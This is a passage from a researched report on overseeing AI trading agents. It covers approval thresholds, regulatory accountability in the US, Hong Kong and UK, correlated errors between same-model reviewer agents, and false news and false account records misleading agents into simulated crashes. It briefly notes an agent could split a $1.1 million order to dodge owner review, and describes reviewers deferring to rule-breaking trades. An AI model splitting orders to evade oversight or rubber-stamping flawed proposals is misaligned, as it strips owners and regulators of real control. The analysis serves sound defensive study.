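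Warnings alone are poor protection against this habit, as Citigroup found when a trader dismissed 711 of them. Fewer and better-chosen requests are more likely to help. Pan suggests deciding where to involve people based on the value at risk, how easily an action could be reversed, and how much uncertainty there is. For the example account, the owner might approve purchases above $500,000 and let code handle smaller ones. The program would then have to add up each day's orders in the same company. Otherwise, the agent could split its $1.1 million purchase into three orders of about $367,000 and avoid the owner's review.

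### Who answers for an agent's trade

Approving a trade is separate from being legally responsible for it. The person who approves it may be a junior employee, and a firm that removes human approval is still responsible for what its system does. Regulators' recent statements mostly apply existing duties to firms that use agents, and don't treat the agent as capable of bearing responsibility.

#### United States

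The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, added AI agents to its annual guidance in December 2025. The guidance, *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), is meant to help brokers identify risks and plan controls. The risks it lists for agents include acting without human sign-off, exceeding their intended authority and being hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

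FINRA says that using generative AI "can implicate rules regarding supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) takes FINRA's report to mean that brokers relying on such tools for supervision need some human oversight, adapted quality testing, or both. On that reading, a broker doesn't necessarily need a person to approve every trade, but it has to keep checking the system after setting it up. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's supervision and recordkeeping duties change materially once a system can act rather than only write.

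Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people regularly check for errors. For the example trade, a broker should be able to show which model generated the proposal, what inputs it received, which checks cut the order to 27,500 shares, and who approved the result.

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a technical way to keep such records. One component allows or denies each action, and only a separate component holds the credentials to carry it out. Each log entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes to the history can be detected. If an entry shows any effect after a denial, the whole record is invalid. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the design, and have tested only a small prototype.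 Even a perfect log of this kind would prove that the approver authorised the trade, but not that she read the screen.

#### Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises the city's banks. Its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said it would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a failure in the bank's controls, as The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports. According to an April 2025 speech on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the HKMA expected banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stages of using generative AI.

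In its updated guidance, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) calls for clear ownership and human oversight throughout an AI system's life, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. The HKMA followed this in November 2026 with a *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. It asked banks how to divide responsibility when they use agents, and whether the industry needs a central register of trusted agents or a "know your agent" standard modelled on customer identity checks, according to The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026).

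The discussion paper contains preliminary views and creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by the researcher Kerry Thornhill. It proposes meaningful human oversight, traceability and human review for customers. Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry has welcomed the paper, though smaller banks may struggle with the model governance demands.

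Thornhill's response distinguishes explaining a rule from having the power to change it. An approver might confirm that the example order fits the 20% issuer limit without knowing why the limit is 20% or being able to lower it when the company looks unusually risky. Thornhill's examples concern loans, but a trading firm could follow the same advice by recording who approved the order, who set the limit and who could have changed it.

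#### United Kingdom

The UK makes individual managers accountable whatever technology they use. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects those records to cover material uses of AI, according to Mondaq's *Decision making in modern financial services*. The manager should also understand the models and their data well enough to judge the risks.

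Knowing whom the regulator will question doesn't settle who pays for the loss. UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, calls liability "a key area of uncertainty" and says that agents make an existing problem worse, especially when several act autonomously. If one company's agent proposed a bad trade because a data supplier sent it a false price, and another company's agent approved the trade, the contracts between the firms might do more than the regulators' statements to determine who pays.

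#### The example trade

Responsibility for the 27,500-share purchase depends largely on who runs the agent. If a US customer connects her own agent to a retail broker, she normally bears the trading loss, and the broker is responsible for the checks that Rule 15c3-5 puts under its control. FINRA's guidance covers tools that brokers use themselves, so it doesn't clearly make a broker responsible for the judgment of a customer's agent. If a UK bank runs the agent, a named senior manager has to answer for how the bank controls it, even if a more junior colleague approved the purchase.

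A firm could make one employee approve hundreds of orders a day and then blame her for the bad one she missed. Under the UK regime, the senior manager would also have to explain why the firm had relied on a check that nobody could carry out properly.

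## How much a second opinion from the same model is worth

A person can't carefully review hundreds of orders a day, so developers often assign the review to a second agent that runs on the same model as the first. AgenticAITA works this way, and its second agent approved all 139 proposals that passed the coded gates. The value of such a reviewer depends on how often it is right and on whether it makes mistakes on the same trades as the proposing agent.

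### The chance that both agents are wrong

Let a be the share of proposals that are flawed, and b the share on which the reviewer reaches the wrong verdict, either by approving a flawed proposal or by refusing a sound one. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, the share of proposals that are flawed but approved is a × b.

Related errors need one more term. Give each proposal two scores. X is 1 if the proposal is flawed and 0 if it is sound, while Y is 1 if the reviewer's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The product XY equals 1 only when both agents are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. The covariance of X and Y is that average minus ab. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Solving for the joint error rate gives

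P(both wrong) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If 10% of proposals are flawed and the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, ab is 0.02 and the square-root term is 0.12. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals at these rates.

| Correlation r | Flawed proposals approved | Catch rate | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80% | 180 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20% | 120 |
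| 0.67 | 100 | 0% | 100 |

The reviewer is right about 800 proposals in every row, so the firm cannot infer r from its overall accuracy. At r = 0.5 it approves 860 proposals, and 9.3% of those are flawed, compared with 10% if there were no reviewer. If each flawed trade lost $60,000, the planned loss on the original example order, flawed trades would lose the firm $3.6 million more at r = 0.5 than at r = 0.

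Correlation also complicates testing with planted errors. If a tester invents the errors, they may be very different from the proposing agent's own errors. A reviewer could then catch 80% of the planted errors and only 20% of the real ones. A better test includes flawed proposals that the agent wrote, with someone else deciding which ones are flawed. The firm can then calculate r from the counts. If the reviewer in the example approved 50 of the 100 flawed proposals, r would be (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.12 = 0.25.

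### Why more reviewers help so little

Three reviewers who each miss 20% of flawed trades will all miss the same flawed trade only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, provided their misses are independent.

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a belief that takeover rumours usually turn out to be true. On 10% of flawed trades, that belief misleads every reviewer. On the other 90%, each one misses independently with probability q. Its total miss rate is still 20%, so 0.10 + 0.90q = 0.20 and q is about 0.11. The share that n reviewers all miss is

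0.10 + 0.90 × qⁿ.

| Reviewers | All miss, unrelated errors | All miss, half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The second reviewer catches nearly all the bad trades that extra reviewers can catch, and later reviewers mostly add false rejections. If any reviewer can veto a trade and each independently rejects 4% of sound orders, three reviewers will together reject 11.5% of them.

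The common cause in this example produces a correlation of about 0.44 between any two reviewers' misses, which is not an extreme assumption. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the same kind of correlation among nine models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

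Kohli converts this into a number of "effective" votes, the number of unrelated judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with an average r of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs of sentences, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

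Those numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. The models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, including many where the 100 people had also disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But these were nine different models, and the errors of agents running on one model are presumably more correlated.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The largest study of this question is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Stanford's HELM project and one from Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

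| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both have the same developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | No data | 8 points |

The last two rows come from a regression that controlled for the models' accuracy. Sharing a developer or architecture raises agreement, but only by a small amount compared with the agreement between unrelated models. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement on errors rose by about 5 points when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate. Replacing a weak reviewer with a stronger one may therefore make its mistakes more similar to the proposing agent's.

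Part of the accuracy effect could come from faults in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues also ran a test without multiple-choice options, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This task is closer to judging an investment, but the researchers supplied the human ratings themselves, and any quirks in those ratings would make all the models appear wrong together.

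The 60% figure can't replace r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often both are wrong. It is still useful when the reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the proposal. Suppose the proposing agent wrongly calculates that the account can buy 30,000 shares. If the reviewer wrongly gets 32,000, the mismatch gives it a reason to look again, but if it also gets 30,000, it will approve the order with extra confidence.

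Forecasting is even closer to what a trading agent does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation would appear among any sensible forecasters, because they are all wrong in the same direction when an event with a 30% chance happens. The gap between the models and the people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 itself, although the human figures come from other research.

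### Whether a judge goes easy on answers like its own

A reviewer could also be too lenient with a proposal because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with models acting as judges of other models' answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply rise with accuracy, since two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure is

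κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

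Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. After controlling for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

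Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which fits the accuracy effect on Helm. Both studies used models that are now well behind the leading ones. The more recent *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make judges' errors more independent.

Self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers over another model's, is the extreme case. It would be a danger if the reviewer used the same model as the proposing agent. But a judge that chooses its own wrong answer may just be unable to solve the problem, and might accept any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge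 biased towards itself should choose its own wrong answer more often than the replacement.

They repeated four earlier studies this way with 16 models. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference varied a lot. In a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answer than another model's. In a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was 8 points less likely to choose its own.

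This suggests that hiding who wrote a proposal would remove only a small part of the problem, because most of the leniency comes from the judge's difficulty with the question. A reviewer on the same model will tend to struggle with the questions the proposing agent got wrong. Authorship labels may still do some harm, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias a judge in either direction.

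Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the practical cost. They had 37 models solve problems from nine collections and check solutions, and calculated

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

In the example with 1,000 proposals, 90% of all proposals are sound. When r = 0, 720 of the 740 approved proposals are sound, a gain of 7.3 percentage points. When r = 0.5, the gain is 0.7 points.

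Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of unrelated models. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Stronger models were more likely to accept their own errors, perhaps because they had already done some checking, and they may well miss the same error twice. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from older families.

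The proposing agent's strength also affects how easily any reviewer can spot its errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult mathematics, and all three spotted errors more easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini was worst at spotting errors in its own answers. Part of the apparent shared-model effect may therefore come from strong models leaving only subtle mistakes.

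### Three causes of shared errors

Both agents get their background knowledge from the same training. If the training text covered the takeover rumours that led to bids and rarely mentioned those that didn't, both agents would overestimate the chance of a bid in the example. Giving the reviewer a fresh context wouldn't help, because the earlier conversation didn't cause the mistake.

Agents can also share habits of reasoning, even when their models come from different developers. In Xue's test with 51 stocks, both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated Alphabet's two classes of shares as separate investments. Gemini proposed positions in them worth 100% of the account, and separately did the same with Home Depot and Lowe's, whose prices also move closely together. Xue found that the models' reasons were mostly about single companies and rarely mentioned diversification. A reviewer with this habit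 would find the argument for each position plausible and miss that the two were effectively one bet.

Deference is a separate problem, in which the reviewer accepts the proposing agent's argument even though it could have reached the right answer alone. It can happen between agents that use different models. Claude Fable, for instance, approved more of the rule-breaking orders in the ReguSim study after reading the trader's reasons. Sharing a model may make deference worse if the reviewer finds reasoning like its own more convincing.

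A developer can partly separate these causes by asking the reviewer about the same trade several times, each time in a fresh context. The first prompt should include only the market and account data, the next should add the order, and the last should give the full proposal with its reasons. If the reviewer goes wrong only after reading the reasons, the problem is deference. If it is wrong from the start, the developer can add the relevant fact, such as how often similar rumours have led to bids. If that fixes the error, the reviewer probably lacked the knowledge, but if the error persists, it looks more like a habit.

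*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but concludes that its data aren't enough to distinguish between them.

### What the same model can still catch

A second run of the same model is useful for catching errors that the model doesn't make consistently. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and long prompts give them many chances to overlook a number. If the proposing agent misreads a holding of 22,500 shares as 2,250, a second run will probably read it correctly. Suppose 40 of 100 flawed proposals contain such slips and the other 60 contain errors the model makes consistently. A reviewer that catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the consistent errors will stop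 42 of the 100 proposals.

The most direct evidence comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, together found 64 errors, only 8 more than its best single review. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

The mixed pair's advantage comes partly from GPT-5.4's strength as a reviewer, since it found 64 errors in a single review. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Opus did better than GPT-5.4 on code but worse on tutorials. The numbers are rough because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The three Opus reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

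Song's results give little support to the idea that a fresh context is enough by itself. Opus's F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it did so in the session that had produced the work, not a significant difference. The errors it found were also about as similar across the two settings as between two fresh sessions. But the fresh-session reviewer didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

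Better instructions and better data look more promising. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 deliberately inserted errors. The models found few when simply asked for a review, and roughly twice as many when one more sentence in the prompt told them to verify the content. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the same judge model that had missed a faulty answer flagged it once it could also read the three source passages, so the missing passages explain the earlier failure.

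For the example trade, a same-model reviewer with the broker's record of the account could notice the 22,500 shares missing from the proposal, and that "considering a bid" in the news article became "about to bid" in the proposal. Both checks compare two documents, so they depend less on the model's opinions. Comparing the documents more carefully won't help if the article itself is false.

Dividing the work may also improve the proposals before anyone reviews them. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) tested a trading system on Claude Opus 4.6, first with one agent doing everything and then with separate agents for finding signals, selecting them and trading. The divided version earned higher returns in both the Chinese and US markets, and the single agent had the deepest losses of any version tested. No agent had the job of refusing trades, so the result supports giving agents narrower tasks but doesn't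 measure the value of a reviewer.

### From test questions to trades

No published experiment seems to have given the same trade proposals to a reviewer on the proposing agent's model and a reviewer on a different model, then compared how many bad proposals each caught. The closest evidence is from *TrustTrade* (2026), which added a risk manager to a trading system running on GPT-4o-mini and found no systematic benefit. Highly correlated errors between the trader and the risk manager would produce this result. But the study measured returns and drawdowns, which are noisy enough to hide the effect of a moderately useful reviewer, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the result may not apply to larger, newer ones.

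*When Agents Trade* (2025) found that changing the underlying model altered profits only modestly, much less than changing the agent's design did. This may mean that different models make similar trading decisions, but different trades can also produce similar profits, especially when every agent is trading the same share.

Test questions differ from trades in ways that could push the correlation up or down. Researchers choose difficult questions, while many trade proposals are routine. Test questions also have a fixed answer, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a share is worth buying. In most of the question-answering studies, each model worked without seeing the other's answer. A trade reviewer usually reads the proposing agent's case first, which may make trade approval worse because deference adds to whatever errors the two already share.

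The direction of the results probably carries over to trading agents, because it appears in several kinds of task, including ones without fixed options. The sizes don't carry over, so r for a particular pair of trading agents may differ from the 0.39 found for judges of sentence pairs.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could collect proposals from agents on two models, have independent people mark the flaws, and let both models review all the proposals to see whether one is simply the better reviewer. If each reviewer saw a separate set of proposals, researchers would need roughly 170 flawed proposals per reviewer to reliably detect a difference between catch rates of 50% and 65%. That would mean about 3,400 proposals in total if 10% are flawed. Giving both reviewers the same proposals would usually reduce that number.

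### Which checks a shared model weakens most

Until someone runs such a test, the best guide is the kind of task each check involves. Lu and colleagues found that models gained more from checking mathematics and logic puzzles than from checking answers that depended on knowledge. A calculation error often shows in the written steps, but a model is likely to accept a false claim if it has learned the same error. The ranking below is an inference from results like these.

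| Check | How much a shared model weakens it | In the example trade |
|---|---|---|
| Limits enforced by code | Hardly at all | Comparing the holding with 20% of equity |
| Arithmetic redone by a model | Somewhat | Recalculating the loss if the shares fall to $38 |
| Comparing the proposal with its sources | Somewhat, or more if the wording is ambiguous | Checking what the takeover article says |
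| Judging the investment case | Heavily | Deciding whether a bid is likely and already reflected in the price |
| Judging ambiguous conduct | Heavily | Deciding whether a series of cancelled orders looks like spoofing |

A check written in code gives the same result whichever model wrote the proposal, provided that the check takes its figures from the broker or the exchange. But if the developer used the same model to write the code, the code may contain the mistake that the agents would have made.

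A second opinion from the same model helps somewhat with arithmetic, because some errors are random slips and others are systematic. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed often on the broker-fee problems described earlier, so even a reviewer from another developer might have repeated the mistake. This matters little in practice because the firm can do the calculation in code.

The investment case and ambiguous conduct are harder to check with fixed rules, because no program or list can determine how much a takeover rumour is worth or whether a trader meant to cancel an order. Developers most want a language model's judgment on these questions, but they are also where a second copy of the same model is least likely to disagree for a good reason. If a same-model reviewer approves the example trade, the firm can be somewhat more confident that the proposal contains no obvious slip, but it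 should hardly raise its estimate of the chance that the bid will happen.

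## When every agent reads the same false report

Running the reviewer on a different model from the proposing agent protects against mistakes that come from the model. It helps much less when the mistake is in something both agents read. If a news site falsely reports that another firm is about to bid for the company in the example, both agents can reason correctly from the report and still agree on a bad trade.

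Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the two causes with an equation. They take the part of each agent's trading that the gap between price and true value doesn't explain, and divide its variance into three. A comes from the agent's model family, S from circumstances that all the agents share, such as the news, and U is unique to the agent. The correlation between two agents is

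(A + S) ÷ (A + S + U) if they use the same model family, and

S ÷ (A + S + U) if they use different ones.

Suppose A is 0.3, S is 0.2 and U is 0.5. The correlation is then 0.5 for agents from the same model family and 0.2 for agents from different families. If a false report raises S to 2, the correlations become 0.82 and 0.71, so switching the reviewer to a different family barely helps. The equation also overstates the benefit of mixing model families, because it assumes that different families share no training-related errors.

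### Following the report through the system

Suppose the false article appears at 10:00 and the proposing agent submits its trade at 10:06. Each stage can work correctly without detecting that the article is false.

| Stage | What it gets right | How it could have gone back to the source |
|---|---|---|
| News feed | Delivers the article with the correct time and publisher | Record whether the publisher did its own reporting or copied another site |
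| Analyst agent | Summarises the article accurately | Look for an announcement from either company |
| Proposing agent | Suggests a purchase that would make sense if a bid were coming | Open the article instead of relying on the summary |
| Risk review | Cuts the order to 27,500 shares | Look up the share price before the article appeared |
| Compliance review | Confirms that the article was public and that the agent read nothing confidential | Read the article for its source, having already found it |

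The compliance reviewer comes closest to catching the problem, because it has to find the article to check when it was published. But a false article can be public too. If the reviewer writes "article confirmed" in the log, a person reading it may think someone has confirmed the bid.

Summaries make this worse by removing reasons for doubt. The article might attribute the bid to one anonymous person, while the analyst might summarize it only as "bid expected".

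The share price before the article matters because it shows how far the price could fall if the report is wrong. Suppose the article had lifted the shares from $36 to $40. If the company denied the report overnight and the shares opened at $36, below the stop-loss, the loss on the new shares would be twice the planned $55,000. The risk reviewer could have calculated this without knowing whether the report was true.

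### False news and false account records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how false information affects a single account. They replayed one October of prices for about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs. An adaptive agent chose its own tools as it went, while a fixed-pipeline agent always moved through analysis, decision and execution.

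| Agent and news | Return | Largest drawdown | Largest single holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% of the account |
| Adaptive, true news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Fixed pipeline, false news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |

The adaptive agent made much bigger bets when it had news to read, whether or not the news was true. With false news, it took about as much risk as with true news but earned less than half the return. The example account's 20% issuer limit would have blocked the agent's largest positions.

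The fixed pipeline kept its holdings small, which limited the damage. Yan and colleagues point out that the agent's decisions still followed the false stories, so it wasn't resistant to misinformation. They also describe its 5.8% return as close to normal, but its runs with accurate information in their other tests returned only about 1%. Its largest holding was 19% of the account both with the false news and in one of those accurate runs, which is better evidence that it stayed close to normal.

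False account records did far more harm to the fixed pipeline. When the record always showed it held a stock, it kept selling, built up short positions worth several times the account, and lost 61% of its money. The adaptive agent's record always showed it held none of a stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose to 9.8% because the market was going up, and an owner who looked only at profits would have seen nothing wrong.

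A separate log held a correct record of the trades throughout, but the agents didn't read it. Yan and colleagues recommend verifying the account's state and checking that the parts of the system agree. Comparing the agent's record with the broker's before each order, as the coded checks described earlier do, would have revealed both errors. A takeover rumour is harder to verify because no broker keeps an official record of whether it is true.

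### Weighing claims by agreement

*TrustTrade* deals with conflicting news by giving more weight to claims on which several agents agree. It blames many bad trades on "uniform trust", the habit of treating everything an agent retrieves as equally reliable. Its method has four steps:

1. Agents on different models each collect their own reports about a company.
2. A program splits the reports into single claims and scores how similar any two claims are in meaning and, if they contain numbers, in value.
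3. It groups similar claims from different reports.
4. It gives each group a score of α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion.

Support is the share of agents that made the claim. Cohesion is the average similarity of the claims in the group, and α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose four of five agents report the takeover bid, and the fifth finds only the company's denial. If α is 0.5 and the four reports have a cohesion of 0.9, the takeover claim scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. The denial has a support of 0.2, and its cohesion is undefined because no other claim matches it. If the program counts undefined cohesion as zero, the denial scores 0.10. The trading agent would then receive the false claim as strong evidence and the true one as weak evidence.

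The method works best against a mistake that only one agent makes, such as misreading a number or inventing a fact. It works badly when several agents have read the same false article, because it measures a claim's support by counting agents rather than original sources. *TrustTrade* acknowledges that its filter can also suppress correct claims that only a minority of agents report.

In tests on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024, the filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26% but increased the largest drawdown from about 3% to 8%. In a test with live data from January and February 2026, the full system, which also uses price trends and a memory of past trades, did better than the alternatives on both return and risk. These tests measured trading results on three stocks and did not measure how often the filter caught a false report.

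The study also asked 19 people at Harvard to trade the same three stocks. They relied on price trends and market indices more than on news, which seems sensible because prices are easier to verify. But a price is independent evidence only if other traders aren't acting on the same false report.

### When hundreds of accounts react together

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a position of 300 shares and a false, unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Adding a risk manager's advice to protect capital made little difference, although this risk manager was only text in the prompt and couldn't refuse a trade.

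Luna was more sceptical of some real hoaxes. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false tweet from a hacked Associated Press account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, usually because the report was unconfirmed. The other two models sold in at least 90% of those cases. But all three sold every time after a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. A firm therefore can't rely on a different model to doubt a false report that the first one accepts, although it may do so.

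Wang and Saxena then used these decisions to drive agents in a simulated market for a stock worth $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the agents' times staggered. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. An equal mix of the three models gave almost identical results, with crashes in 92% of runs with 200 agents and every run with 400.

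Mixing models helped more when a large seller, rather than a headline, started the fall. The seller alone pushed the price down by 9.2%. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%, compared with 12.8% for 400 agents on mixed models, because Luna doesn't sell in response to a price drop alone. Mixing models can therefore make agents' reactions to a falling price more varied, but it doesn't help against a headline that all the models accept.

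### Why each order passes its own review

In the simulation, each agent's sale was worth about $30,000. An order like this would pass every coded check in the example system. A risk reviewer would probably approve it because selling reduces the account's exposure, and a compliance reviewer would see an ordinary reaction to public news.

The harm comes from the total size and timing of the sales. Four hundred agents together held 120,000 shares. When a single seller sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. When the agents sold up to 120,000 shares within about four minutes, it fell by 9.6%. No account's reviewer could see the other 399 orders.

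The same thing could happen with purchases, though Wang and Saxena tested only bad news. If 100 accounts identical to the example account acted on the takeover report, they would buy 2.75 million shares for $110 million. Each would stay within its issuer limit, because that limit restricts how much of an account is in one company, not how many of the company's shares the accounts buy in total. Their purchases could also push up the price, which agents might then take as confirmation of the bid.

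A stop-loss that protects one account can be dangerous when hundreds of accounts have the same one. After a denial, all 100 stop-losses at $38 would trigger together. Wang and Saxena also tried stop-losses that sold once an agent was down 3%. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half, as each round of selling set off another.

### What controls inside each trading system change

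Wang and Saxena tested three controls that don't depend on the model's judgment about the trade:

- Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They don't force it to sell.
- A fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute.
- Corroboration prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

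The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | After the false headline | After the large seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Hard limits help less against the false headline because the agents sell before any of them has lost money. About 6% of runs with the headline and hard limits still crashed. Corroboration removes the headline's effect but doesn't help when agents react to prices. It can also fail if a second outlet copies the first. When corroboration failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed.

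The fast halt also stops some harmless trading. It froze the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour, and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. The simulation suggests that the halt is unlikely to trap investors when bad news is true. When the stock's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price roughly another 10% below the new value. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of that value. This result depends on the simulation's other traders, who always know what the stock is worth. Real traders might stop buying until they knew whether the news was true.

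These controls are uncommon in published designs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs, including TradingAgents and FinCon, and found none that both records where news came from and requires a second source. None of the seven with released code enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

US exchanges have a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which pauses trading in a stock after a sharp price move. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The false headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

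The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose a stock falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower boundary is $91.96, so the price is still just inside. If the stock fell the same amount in one minute, the average would be $99.20 and the boundary $94.24, so the price would hit the boundary before reaching $92.

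The crashes also depended on many agents selling everything within the same few minutes. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way, and nobody has shown that they do.

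### When agreement improves prices

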